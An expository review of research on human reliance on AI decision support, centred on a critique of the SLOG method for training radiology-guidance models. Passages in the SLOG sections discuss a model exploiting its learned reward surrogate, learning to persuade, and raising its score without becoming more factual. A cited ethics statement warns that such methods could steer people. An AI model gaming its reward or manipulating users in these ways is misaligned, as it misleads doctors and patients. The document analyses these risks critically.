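A combined score for appropriate reliance can hide how people respond to wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The study found no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

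All of these measures apply only when people receive a recommendation they can accept or reject. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. When they reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, they had to leave out participants who had seen only examples or highlighted words, because these people had received no recommendation.

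Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks, asked people how much they intended to rely on the system. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues report reliance even for a design that gives no recommendation. They presumably counted agreement with the model's hidden answer as reliance, but people can agree with an answer they never saw because the case misleads them and the model in the same way.

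In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) raise the same difficulty for language models that argue for both options or refuse to pick one. They suggest defining reliance by its outcome, so that over-reliance means relying on the model and not getting the desired result, and under-reliance means failing without the model when relying on it would have worked. These definitions suit guidance better, but someone still has to determine whether the person relied on the text at all.

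If researchers know which statements in the guidance are false, they can measure over-reliance with a comparison group that gets no help. Over-reliance is the extra errors people make, compared with that group, when the guidance contains a false statement about the case. If 20% of unaided doctors get a case wrong, and 35% do after reading a false statement about it, over-reliance is 15 percentage points. Under-reliance is the share of errors that remain when the guidance contains a true statement that is enough to settle the case. The same comparison works for omissions, when doctors miss a finding because the guidance didn't mention it. It measures the effect on a group, so it can't identify which doctors the guidance misled.

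### Ability and readiness to say yes

Guidance can also change how readily people diagnose a condition without making them any better at recognising it. Signal detection theory separates the two. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of real cases in which the reader says yes, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of healthy cases in which the reader says yes. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. Then:

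sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the reader is better at telling the two kinds of case apart. A negative c means the reader leans towards yes, and a positive c means the reader leans towards no.

| | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 80% | 30% | 0.842 | −0.524 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Reader B | 90% | about 47% | 1.282 | −0.084 | 1.37 | −0.60 |

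Readers A and B are equally good at telling the cases apart, but B says yes much more readily. For comparison, *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) measured a d′ of 1.36 for people who had to tell GPT-4's answers from human ones.

If guidance turned reader A into reader B, its developers could truthfully report that doctors found 90% of effusions instead of 80%. But if a fifth of patients have an effusion, the reader's overall accuracy would fall from 72% to 61%. That might be a good trade where a missed case is far worse than a false alarm, but the hospital could make it without a model by telling doctors to report an effusion more readily.

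In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts practised telling real images from AI-generated ones. Their discrimination (d′) rose by 0.36, while their response bias (c) changed by only −0.12, which could be chance.

The calculation assumes that the evidence for healthy and diseased cases follows two normal curves of equal width. It does not work at rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds half a hit to the count and one case to the total. A reader with 20 hits out of 20 then has a rate of 20.5 / 21, or 97.6%.

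### What a sound trial needs

A trial needs at least four randomly assigned groups to test whether guidance helps and whether any benefit comes from leaving out the prediction.

| Group | What participants see | What comparing it with guidance shows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The case | Whether guidance improves decisions at all |
| Recommendation | The case and the model's answer | Whether guidance is better than an answer |
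| Recommendation with explanation | The case, the answer and the reasons | Whether hiding the answer adds anything once people have reasons |
| Guidance | The case and the guidance | |

A fifth group, given meaningless guidance, is also useful. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, some participants saw words highlighted at random. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the results. Real highlighting raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, similar examples by 8, and random highlighting by 7. Without the random version, readers would probably have attributed the whole 10 points to which words were highlighted. The machine was much better than the participants at this task, so anything that made people more willing to follow it could have helped.

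The trial also has to include cases where the machine is wrong. Suppose people are right 78% of the time alone. With a recommendation, they are right 90% of the time when the machine is right and 40% when it is wrong. If the machine is never wrong in the trial, the recommendation seems to add 12 points. If it is wrong in 10% of cases, people are right 85% of the time. If it is wrong in 30%, they are right 75% of the time and would do better without it. A trial should therefore report results separately for cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong, and base its overall figure on an error rate close to that of the real system. For guidance, the errors should include omissions as well as false statements.

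In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided alone first and then saw the advice. Researchers need that first answer to compute relative AI reliance, but asking for it may make people think harder than they would at work. A guidance trial doesn't need it if participants are randomly assigned to get guidance or no help. A bigger weakness is that 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople or crowdworkers. A layperson may learn a lot from a sentence that points out an opacity at the base of a lung, but the opacity would be obvious to a radiologist. A third of the experiments also simulated the AI.

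Trials should also record the time per case, because a gain of one percentage point might not be worth an extra two minutes per scan. Time also helps explain the results, since participants in a study by Rastogi and colleagues rejected more false predictions when they had longer to think.

Finally, participants should decide some new cases without help after the guided ones, and ideally again weeks later. Guidance might teach people what to look for, or it might make them stop searching the scan themselves, and their accuracy with guidance doesn't show which happened. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) cites a study by Gajos and Mamykina in which people learned from explanations shown without a recommendation, so a benefit is possible. Raees and Papangelis note that experiments on reliance rarely measure loss of skill.

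### How well an ideal user could do

If guidance raises accuracy by two points in a trial, the trial alone can't show how much more the information would have allowed. Guo, Hullman and their co-authors use decision theory to calculate how well an ideal user would do with the same information. This user knows how often each signal occurs with and without the disease, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The value of information is the ideal user's expected payoff with the signal minus the expected payoff without it.

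In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. Performing it is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it is worth a fixed amount in between, here 0.5. Suppose 20% of patients have the disease, and a sentence in the guidance appears for 90% of them and 10% of the others, as in the effusion example.

Without the sentence, a biopsy has an expected worth of 0.2, so the ideal user never performs one and gets 0.5 per patient. With the guidance, the sentence appears for 26% of patients, and 69% of those have the disease, so the ideal user performs a biopsy on them. The other 74% don't get one:

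0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.5 ≈ 0.55

The value of the sentence is 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05. Perfect knowledge of who has the disease would be worth 0.10, so the sentence provides half of the possible gain. If the guidance raised doctors' average payoff by only 0.02, they would be getting 40% of its value.

The vaguer sentence from the earlier example is worth nothing here because it raises the probability of disease only to 33%. Patients with that sentence are still probably healthy, so the ideal user still performs no biopsies. If skipping the biopsy were worth 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same sentence would be worth 0.03. A text can therefore contain information about a disease but have no value for a particular decision.

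Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the case and the model's prediction can't help an ideal user who already has both. Likewise, guidance generated from a scan can't help an ideal doctor who has the scan, because everything in the guidance was already there. Guidance can therefore help only to the extent that people fail to use all the information in the scan themselves. To measure this shortfall, the researchers compare the ideal user's payoff from the full case with the payoff from knowing only what unaided people decided. The difference is the most that better use of the case could add.

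A test of this method used chest X-ray records and the biopsy payoffs. An ideal user with the full patient data gained about 0.12 over one who knew only how common the disease was. The test simulated doctors' decisions by applying rules to the radiology reports, and the four types of explanation tested added little to these decisions. But the simulated doctors also fell about 0.12 short of the ideal user. Taken literally, this means their decisions contained almost no useful information, so they were probably a poor stand-in for real radiologists.

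The benchmark has been more informative for experiments with real participants. In the hotel-review task, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of finding complementarity, and a small pilot could have shown this in advance.

Guo and colleagues also used it to examine why people fell short in an experiment by Bansal and co-authors with questions from a law-school admission test. They divided the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. People followed the AI more than the ideal user would have, but nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss. If the same is true of guidance, general warnings to trust it less will do little good,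 and doctors need help telling which statements to check.

### What human-AI teams usually achieve

The hardest standard for guidance to meet is complementarity, which means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the machine alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

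When people outperformed the AI, teams did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

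Most of those systems predate generative AI. A newer synthesis by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative systems and draws on almost entirely different studies. AI agents search for the papers, extract the data and update the results. As of October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers and showed the same pattern, with g = 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

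Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 synthesis, but in the 2026 synthesis, human-AI teams gained more over people alone when the AI gave an explanation. The 2026 result is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. Neither synthesis estimates the effect of guidance separately, so they provide a baseline for guidance but no direct evidence about it.

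A trial that compares guided doctors only with unaided doctors will probably find a benefit, since most forms of AI support help. To test for complementarity, which means that doctors and the machine together outperform either alone, researchers also need to measure the accuracy of a machine working alone, such as a classifier trained on the same data.

Beating that classifier may get harder as models improve. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining their judgements raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers could have raised it by at most 8.9 points. To gain more, guidance would have to lead people to the right answer on cases that both they and the AI would otherwise get wrong.

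## Training a model to write guidance: the SLOG method and its results

SLOG, short for Surrogate-based Learning to Guide, takes a model that already writes radiology reports and retrains it to write text that leads to better decisions. Doctors couldn't rate every text the model produces during training, so SLOG collects a modest number of their ratings, fits a second model to predict them, and uses its predictions to rate the remaining texts.

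### The method step by step

In 2023, Banerjee and colleagues described the method as a loop:

1. Train a captioner, the vision-language model that will write the guidance, on existing pairs of scans and reports.
2. Let the captioner write guidance for a small set of scans, and ask the decision maker to score each text for how well it supports a decision.
3. Fit the surrogate, a much smaller model that takes the captioner's internal representation of a text (a list of numbers) and predicts its score.
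4. Freeze the surrogate and fine-tune the captioner to write texts that the surrogate scores highly.
5. Start again from step 2 with the new captioner. The surrogate needs refitting each time, because fine-tuning changes the representation it works from.

The surrogate needs to stay frozen in step 4 because training raises the predicted score in any way available. If the surrogate could change too, the easiest way would be to make it predict higher scores for the same guidance.

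In their 2024 paper, Banerjee and colleagues changed the score to measure whether the decisions made from the text are right, rather than someone's opinion of the text. The surrogate learns to predict which of the decision maker's marks for the 14 conditions will be correct. This is a better target because people can like a text that doesn't help them, but it also rewards leakage.

In the X-ray experiments, the decision maker was a human proxy, a neural network that took a scan and a text and marked the 14 conditions. The researchers trained it on a tenth of the training data, using labels that an automatic tool had extracted from the radiologists' impressions. A network does better on cases it was trained on than on new ones, so they split these data into parts and rated each part with a proxy trained on the others. Then they fitted the surrogate and fine-tuned the captioner for ten passes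 through the full training data. They went through these steps only once, so the surrogate was never trained on the texts that the fine-tuned captioner wrote, which are the ones it is most likely to overrate.

### The loss

During fine-tuning, the captioner's parameters change so as to minimise

loss = caption cross-entropy − λ × mean estimated quality

The cross-entropy measures how well the captioner reproduces real reports. The captioner assigns a probability to each word the radiologist wrote, based on the scan and the preceding words. The loss for each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so it is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50%, and 4.6 for 1%. The cross-entropy is the average loss per word.

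The estimated quality is the surrogate's prediction, averaged over the captioner's texts. It has a minus sign in the loss so that minimizing the loss favors higher quality. λ determines how far the captioner's texts can depart from real reports in exchange for a higher estimate.

Suppose one version of the captioner has a cross-entropy of 2.00 and an estimated quality of 0.60, while another has 2.05 and 0.70. With λ = 0.1, their losses are 1.94 and 1.98, so the first version, which is closer to real reports, has the lower loss. With λ = 10, the losses are −4.00 and −4.95, so the second version, which has the higher estimated quality, has the lower loss. The two losses are equal at λ = 0.5.

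If λ is zero, SLOG is just further training on reports. If λ is very large, the captioner can write anything that raises the surrogate's estimate, even text unrelated to the scan. Banerjee and colleagues rely on the cross-entropy to prevent this. They set λ to 10 in the January 2025 revision of the paper.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback

SLOG resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for adapting language models to what people want. In that method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The reward model then scores many more answers from the language model, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. SLOG's surrogate serves the same purpose as the reward model.

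Banerjee and colleagues leave out the reinforcement learning. Words can't change gradually, so there is no direct way to calculate how a tiny change in the captioner would affect a score based on the words alone. In the original design, the surrogate works from the captioner's internal numbers, which do change gradually. The software can then calculate how each parameter affects the estimated quality and adjust all the parameters at once. The researchers chose this approach for efficiency. The saving is plausible, but they didn't measure it, because their experiments compare SLOG only with ordinary captioners.

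Banerjee and colleagues also describe different aims for the two methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is meant to make a model more factual and fair in general, while SLOG is meant to adapt guidance to one decision. But both train a model against a learned score, so the model can learn to exploit any mistake in that score. If the score comes from people's own choices instead of correct diagnoses, the model may also learn to persuade.

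### The 2023 pilot

The 2023 pilot tested only whether a surrogate could predict the scores. Banerjee and colleagues trained it on 7,374 examples and tested it on 1,627, using scores calculated from report labels instead of ratings by doctors. Its typical error (root mean squared error) on the test examples was 0.1828. They call this "well within the variance" of the scores, which they give as 0.1817, and conclude that even a simple model can generalise human judgements.

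The conclusion depends on whether 0.1817 is a variance or a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the standard deviation is its square root, 0.43, and the surrogate explains about 82% of the variation in the scores. If it is a standard deviation, the surrogate has learned nothing useful, because guessing the average score every time would give an error of 0.1817, very slightly lower than the surrogate's.

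The second reading is more likely. In a workshop version of the paper, Banerjee and colleagues repeated the test with nearly twice as much data and reported an error of 0.1744 against a "variance" of 0.1701. A surrogate that had learned nothing would produce such a near-match both times, while an error would be this close to a true variance only by coincidence. The size of the numbers also supports this reading. The scores are sums of whole numbers over 14 labels, so a spread this small suggests that the researchers rescaled them, perhaps to between 0 and 1. On that scale the largest possible variance is 0.25, which occurs when half the reports score 0 and half score 1. A variance of 0.18 would mean that most reports scored near 0 or 1, which would be strange for a sum of 14 labels.

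The failure may come from how the researchers built the training data. They had scores for the radiologists' reports but no internal representations of them, so they paired each score with the representation of the captioner's own text for the same scan. The surrogate therefore had to predict one text's score from another text's representation. The researchers gave more weight to examples where the two texts overlapped, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

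Neither version of the pilot reports a test of guidance from a fine-tuned captioner, although the introduction to the workshop version says the experiments indicate that such guidance can support high-quality decisions. The pilot's result doesn't carry over to the later experiments because they use a different kind of surrogate with a different target.

### Results on synthetic images and chest X-rays

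Banerjee and colleagues published their fullest experiments in March 2026. One used six decision rules on ClevR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple objects such as cubes and spheres. SLOG raised macro F1 from 94.42 to 96.88, closing about 44% of the gap to a perfect score of 100. The decisions came from pattern matching on the captions, with no human or simulated reader, so the result shows that the captions stated the relevant facts more often.

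The main experiment used MIMIC-CXR, the public collection of scans and reports used to train R2Gen. The researchers applied SLOG to R2Gen and two later models based on it: R2GenCMN, which has a memory that links image patterns with text patterns, and R2GenMamba, which uses a newer type of sequence model. The table gives micro F1 over the 14 conditions. The "further training" column is the fairest baseline because those captioners received extra training on reports, but without the surrogate.

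| Captioner | Source of the decisions | Pretrained | Further training | SLOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | Human proxy | 32.19 | 32.55 | 33.91 |
| R2GenCMN | Human proxy | 29.53 | 31.34 | 32.04 |
| R2GenMamba | Human proxy | 29.71 | 30.97 | 32.90 |
| R2Gen | CheXbert | 31.62 | 27.84 | 34.43 |
| R2GenCMN | CheXbert | 36.00 | 35.48 | 38.82 |
| R2GenMamba | CheXbert | 29.85 | 36.12 | 37.13 |

With the human proxy, SLOG gains 1.7 to 3.2 points over the pretrained captioners, but only 0.7 to 1.9 over those with further training. For R2GenCMN, further training alone accounts for 1.8 of the 2.5 points. The gains are small, and the researchers report no margins of error. Still, SLOG beats both baselines in all six rows and in all six comparisons of macro F1.

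The results tables do not identify the source of the decisions in the first three rows, but it seems almost certain that they came from the human proxy, which Banerjee and colleagues call necessary for evaluation. If so, the same kind of network supplied the training signal and made the decisions used to evaluate SLOG. The surrogate had learned which texts led this proxy to correct decisions, so SLOG may partly have learned to write texts that suit the proxy. The CheXbert rows are a useful check because CheXbert had no part in the training, but it reads only the text, so leaks raise the score.

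The proxy receives the scan as well as the text, so it might do just as well, or even better, with the scan alone. The experiment cannot rule this out because it only compares one text with another. The researchers also did not compare guidance with a classifier's prediction.

Results varied widely between conditions, which the averages don't show. For pleural effusion, the proxy's F1 with R2Gen was 57.06 after SLOG, compared with 50.61 after further training alone. Recall rose from 40% to 52%, while precision fell from 69% to 63%. For pneumonia, the proxy found only one of the 153 true cases (0.65%) with R2Gen and SLOG. It found three with R2GenCMN and SLOG, one fewer than with further training alone, and none with R2GenMamba. It found no fractures with any captioner. A doctor like the one in the opening example, who has to decide about pneumonia, would have got almost nothing from this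 guidance unless they could work out the diagnosis from sentences that the proxy couldn't use.

An example from the January 2025 revision shows how SLOG changes the text. In a scan of a patient with a breathing tube, the radiologist had described a moderately enlarged heart and streaky shadows at the bases of both lungs, probably from partial collapse. The pretrained captioner mentioned the tube and low lung volumes but reported nothing else wrong. SLOG's text added a mildly enlarged heart and patchy shadows at the lung bases that "likely reflect areas of atelectasis", the medical term for partial collapse. This is a clear improvement, although the text still left out a feeding tube and a line in a vein. It also names the diagnosis, because atelectasis is one of the 14 labels.

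### How much feedback SLOG needs

Banerjee and colleagues repeated the R2GenCMN experiment with less data for the proxy and the surrogate.

| Share of training data with feedback | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (further training only) | 31.34 | 19.12 |
| 1% | 31.89 | 19.72 |
| 5% | 32.06 | 20.12 |
| 10% | 32.04 | 20.25 |

If the results hold for real ratings, they make the method more practical. With 200,000 training scans, for example, 1% would mean asking doctors to make decisions on 2,000 cases. A hospital could organise that, but 20,000 would be much harder.

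Ten times as much feedback added only 0.15 points of micro F1, which may also mean that the content of the feedback doesn't matter much. A crude signal, such as a preference for texts that mention more abnormalities, might produce most of the gain, and a surrogate could learn that from few examples. Researchers could test this by training a surrogate on shuffled scores, or by rewarding the captioner for each condition it mentions. If either did as well as SLOG, the ratings would be unnecessary.

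### One pulmonologist and 55 cases

A test with a doctor gives some support to this suspicion. A pulmonologist with three years of clinical experience marked the 14 conditions for 55 cases, once using SLOG's text and once using text from R2GenCMN with further training. The texts came in random order, and the doctor did not know which model wrote each one. The doctor's macro F1 was 25.34 with SLOG and 22.98 with R2GenCMN, and micro F1 was 31.83 and 29.51, respectively.

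With one doctor and 55 cases, these differences could easily be due to chance. F1 for an enlarged heart, one of SLOG's best results, rose from 32 to 46, but the 95% intervals are 9 to 52 and 23 to 63, and the intervals overlap for every other condition too. Two of the 14 conditions had no true cases in the sample, so the doctor's only possible errors on them were false positives.

The raw counts say more than the F1 scores. Added up over all conditions, they come to 770 decisions per captioner:

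| | Further training | SLOG |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions correctly marked present | 36 | 46 |
| Conditions wrongly marked present | 108 | 143 |
| Conditions missed | 64 | 54 |
| Conditions correctly not marked present | 562 | 527 |

SLOG added ten true positives and 35 false positives, raising total errors from 172 to 197. This is worthwhile only if missing a condition is at least three and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Banerjee and colleagues point out that medicine often treats over-detection as the lesser risk, and for some conditions the extra false alarms would be justified. But for lung lesions, false positives rose from 3 to 13 while true positives rose by only one, and each false alarm could lead to another scan or a biopsy. The doctor also recognised only one of the nine normal scans with SLOG's text, compared with four with the other text.

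The doctor found 36% of the true conditions with the baseline text and 46% with SLOG's, while the false-alarm rate rose from 16% to 21%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.69, while the criterion (c) fell from 0.67 to 0.45. This suggests that SLOG mostly made the doctor more willing to mark a condition as present, though the calculation is rough because it pools 14 very different conditions.

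Some of the false alarms may not be real errors by either captioner. The proxy's training labels came from impressions, the radiologists' summaries. If the labels in this test did too, a true statement counts as an error whenever the radiologist left the finding out of the impression. This could explain why the doctor was counted as wrongly marking tubes and other devices as present 16 or 17 times, since a radiologist may not repeat that a tube is still in place. It is a poor explanation for the false alarms about lesions, or for the rise from one to five in those about a collapsed lung, because radiologists rarely leave these findings out.

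The doctor may not have seen the scans, since Banerjee and colleagues describe giving the doctor reports and never mention images. If the doctor had only the text, the test measured what a trained reader infers from each report, and the extra false alarms probably come from false or misleading statements in the reports. Under learning to guide, the doctor is supposed to look at the scan too, and could have caught some of these errors. If the doctor did have the scans, finding only 36% or 46% of the labelled conditions would be a surprisingly poor result.

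In either case, the doctor had a text from one of the captioners. No group worked without guidance or received a prediction instead, so the test cannot show that guidance helps doctors, or that it helps them more than a prediction would.

### Does SLOG make guidance more factual?

No part of SLOG's loss measures whether the sentences in the guidance are true, though Banerjee and colleagues claim that the method maximises factuality. The cross-entropy term rewards text that resembles real reports, which encourages true statements indirectly, but ordinary captioners get the same training. SLOG adds the surrogate's estimate of whether the human proxy will mark the conditions correctly.

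That estimate can rise without the guidance becoming more factual. The surrogate may be wrong about a text, or the proxy may produce the correct labels despite a false text because it also has the scan. The 14 labels also cover only part of a report's content. If the guidance describes a right-sided effusion as being on the left, the proxy can still correctly mark effusion as present, but a doctor who relied on the guidance might put a needle into the wrong side of the chest.

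In the January 2025 revision, R2Gen's texts had an estimated quality of 0.31 with further training alone and 4.26 with SLOG, a nearly fourteenfold difference. Micro F1 for the proxy's decisions, which the surrogate is supposed to predict, rose only from 26.19 to 27.35. The two scales aren't comparable, so these results don't prove that SLOG exploited the surrogate, but they show that the estimate can rise sharply with little improvement in the decisions. BLEU-4 stayed at 0.11, but a low overlap score that doesn't change is weak evidence that the text is still accurate.

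The pulmonologist's extra false alarms are also evidence against the claim. To test the claim properly, radiologists would have to check each sentence against the scan without knowing which model wrote it. They would need to count false statements and omissions separately, since SLOG could reduce one and increase the other.

### Stronger models and guidance without fine-tuning

The captioners in these experiments are small, specialised networks, and two of them are several years old (R2Gen dates from 2020 and R2GenCMN from 2021). Many newer report generators build on large language models. Banerjee and colleagues did not compare SLOG with any current generator, and F1 scores from other papers can't replace that comparison, because they depend so much on who or what makes the decisions. For example, the same SLOG texts from R2GenCMN score 32.04 with the human proxy and 38.82 with CheXbert.

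A better captioner than R2Gen might benefit less from SLOG, because it already reports most of what matters, or more, because it can describe details that R2Gen can't. The researchers considered LLaVA, a general-purpose vision-language model, but left it out because its micro F1 before fine-tuning was only 13.66 and SLOG can't turn a poor captioner into a good one.

In their 2026 follow-up, Banerjee and colleagues dropped fine-tuning, partly because of its cost. Their new method, ConfGuide, uses a classifier to select the conditions. MedGemma 27B, a medical vision-language model from Google, then writes two or three sentences for and against each one. Its instructions are to point to exact places in the image, name the most likely alternative, and state when one side has no evidence.

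The tests used 500 X-rays from a different collection, with two general vision-language models as simulated doctors. Unlike the SLOG experiments, they included a baseline without guidance, in which the simulated doctor had only the image and the conditions the classifier had selected. Guidance raised micro F1 from 47.07 to 50.76 with GPT-4o-mini and from 42.34 to 48.94 with Qwen3-VL-8B. Macro F1 rose by less than one point with each model. Most of the gain came from rejecting conditions that the classifier had wrongly selected.

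The guidance also led to some serious errors. The classifier had selected eight of the nine true cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can be an emergency. Both simulated doctors rejected all eight when given guidance, although Qwen had accepted two without it. Arguments against a condition can evidently outweigh correct evidence for it, at least for a language model.

A bigger problem is that the classifier takes some decisions away from the doctor. Conditions it doesn't select count as absent, and neither the simulated doctors nor the clinicians in a small user study could review them. The classifier alone decides on those conditions, much as in learning to defer. The researchers let it miss up to 45% of the true conditions per scan on average, and it missed 43% on the test images. They had tried a cap of 10%, but that left an average of 11.6 of the 14 conditions on the list, so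 it barely shortened the guidance. The doctor would need at least to see the full list of conditions and be able to reopen any of them.

In the user study, two clinicians made 15 decisions each. Banerjee and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the guidance helped with some conditions and failed with a minority. They say that reliable conclusions need a much larger study.

### Training with real people in the loop

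SLOG was meant to learn from a human expert, but in the published experiments a network took the expert's place during training. *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (2019) shows that real people can take part. In its method, people first make decisions using the system's current way of presenting each case. A model, called the human proxy, learns to imitate those decisions. The system then changes its presentation so that the proxy decides better, and the cycle repeats with the same people or new ones. The proxy needs to be accurate only for presentations close to the current one, because the next round of human decisions corrects it. SLOG's pipeline runs only once, so it lacks this correction.

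In one experiment, 12 computer science students judged whether the points in scatterplots formed an X or an O. Each plot was a flat view of 40 points in three dimensions, and the shape was visible only from the right angle. Over five rounds of 15 plots, the system rotated the view according to the students' answers. Accuracy rose from 68% to 91%, and three quarters of the students got every plot right in the last round. The students received no predictions or feedback. They had already completed a full training phase, so practice probably explains little of the improvement.

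A machine classifier could sort the plots perfectly from the starting view, which people found unintelligible. A presentation can therefore contain all the information needed for a decision and still be useless to the person making it. This is why a network is a risky substitute for a doctor in SLOG's training.

In a larger experiment, online workers made about 6,000 decisions on loan applications. The system advised them by showing a face, presented as an algorithmic assistant, whose expression it learned to vary. People were right 57.5% of the time without advice and 69% with the trained face, almost as often as people who saw the model's predicted probability. The model alone was right 73% of the time. In the first round, when the expressions were still arbitrary, people were less accurate with the face than with no advice, so they were already using it to decide.

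The face probably conveyed much of the model's prediction, but it also carried information beyond a yes or no, since accuracy fell when the researchers swapped faces among applications for which the proxy predicted the same decision. Of the people who had the face, 83% said they had relied on the application data at least as much as on the advice, compared with 47% of those shown a prediction. Self-reports of reliance are weak evidence, however. A face is also harder to question than a sentence, and a bank could hardly use one to explain to an applicant why it had refused a loan.

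The third experiment was only a simulation, but it gives a better reason to train advice around the person who will use it. A simulated emergency doctor estimated a patient's risk and knew how long the patient had waited before coming in, information the model lacked. A model trained for its own accuracy used race and income as rough proxies for the waiting time. This made it more accurate alone, but the doctor then tended to leave the waiting time out. The new method learned to drop race and income so that the doctor would add the actual waiting time. This doctor's accuracy rose from 89.4% to 100%. Another simulated doctor always added the waiting time, and so counted part of it twice with the ordinary model. That doctor's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 100%. For a doctor who never used the waiting time, the method made no difference.

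To advise people well, the system has to learn their habits and biases. The paper's ethics statement warns that this information is sensitive and that someone could use the same methods to steer people towards goals that are not their own.

### Choosing the form of support for each person

The 2023 proposal for SLOG promised guidance adapted to "the specific task and human expert at hand", but a single proxy can't show whether such tailoring works for different people. Modiste, the tool Bhatt, Chen and colleagues present in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, instead learns which form of support a particular person needs for a particular case, without changing the support itself.

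Modiste starts with no information about the person. For each new case, it estimates how likely the person is to make a mistake with each form of support, including none. One version finds similar cases that the person has already answered with that form of support and calculates how often the person was wrong. Modiste then chooses the support with the lowest estimated error, adjusted so that it also tries options it has little data on. After the person answers, it records whether they were right and updates its estimates. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which a system chooses an option for each case and learns only how that option turned out.

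Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 online participants on two tasks. In one, 30 people classified 100 pictures of animals with no help, a model's prediction, or labels from other people. Participants made significantly fewer errors with the version of Modiste based on similar cases than with any fixed form of support, and fewer than with a policy learned from other participants. But the researchers had blurred or otherwise corrupted the pictures so that different forms of support worked for different animals, and each method had only five participants. The experiment shows that Modiste can find such differences when they are large and deliberate.

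The other task had no built-in differences of this kind. Fifty people answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from a language model. Modiste did better than giving no help, but on average no better than always showing the model's answer, because most participants did better with the answer on most topics. However, Modiste learned to withhold the answer from some people who were good at mathematics, the one topic where the model was weak.

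These experiments didn't test guidance, because the model's answer and the other people's labels are both recommendations. Modiste could offer guidance as one more option, perhaps describing some scans to a radiologist and leaving others without comment. That would require a correct answer soon after each decision. An online quiz can provide one within a second, but confirming a finding on a chest X-ray might take weeks, and for many patients it never happens.

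## What changes when the recommendation is left out

The tests of SLOG never compared guidance with a recommendation. Other researchers have made a similar comparison with simpler material, by taking a model that gives an answer with reasons and showing some people only the reasons. Unlike guidance, this explanation-only support gives reasons for an answer the model has already chosen, but tests of it have included far more people.

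### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers wrote the fake ones by imagining a stay at one of 20 Chicago hotels. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word correctly labeled 87% of reviews not used to train it. Each version of the display was tested with 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

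The displays formed a scale between full human agency, where people decide alone, and full automation. Some participants saw only the review. Others also got help that left out the predicted label: the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in one colour, the same words shaded by weight (a heatmap), or the most similar genuine and fake reviews. The highlighting did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", because that would have revealed the prediction. Closer to full automation, people saw the predicted label alone, with an explanation, or with a statement that the machine was about 87% accurate.

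| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Highlighting, heatmap or similar reviews, no label | Between 51.1% and 61.9% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and stated accuracy | 74.6% |
| Machine alone | 87.0% |

Without the label, both kinds of highlighting helped a little, and the similar reviews made no significant difference. The benefit of highlighting may have come from the three practice reviews. One of these was a fake full of highlighted "my"s, and a participant reported looking for that pattern afterwards. Guo and colleagues calculated a ten-point gain from highlighting, from 61.9% to 72.5%, but this was the gain from adding highlighting to the label.

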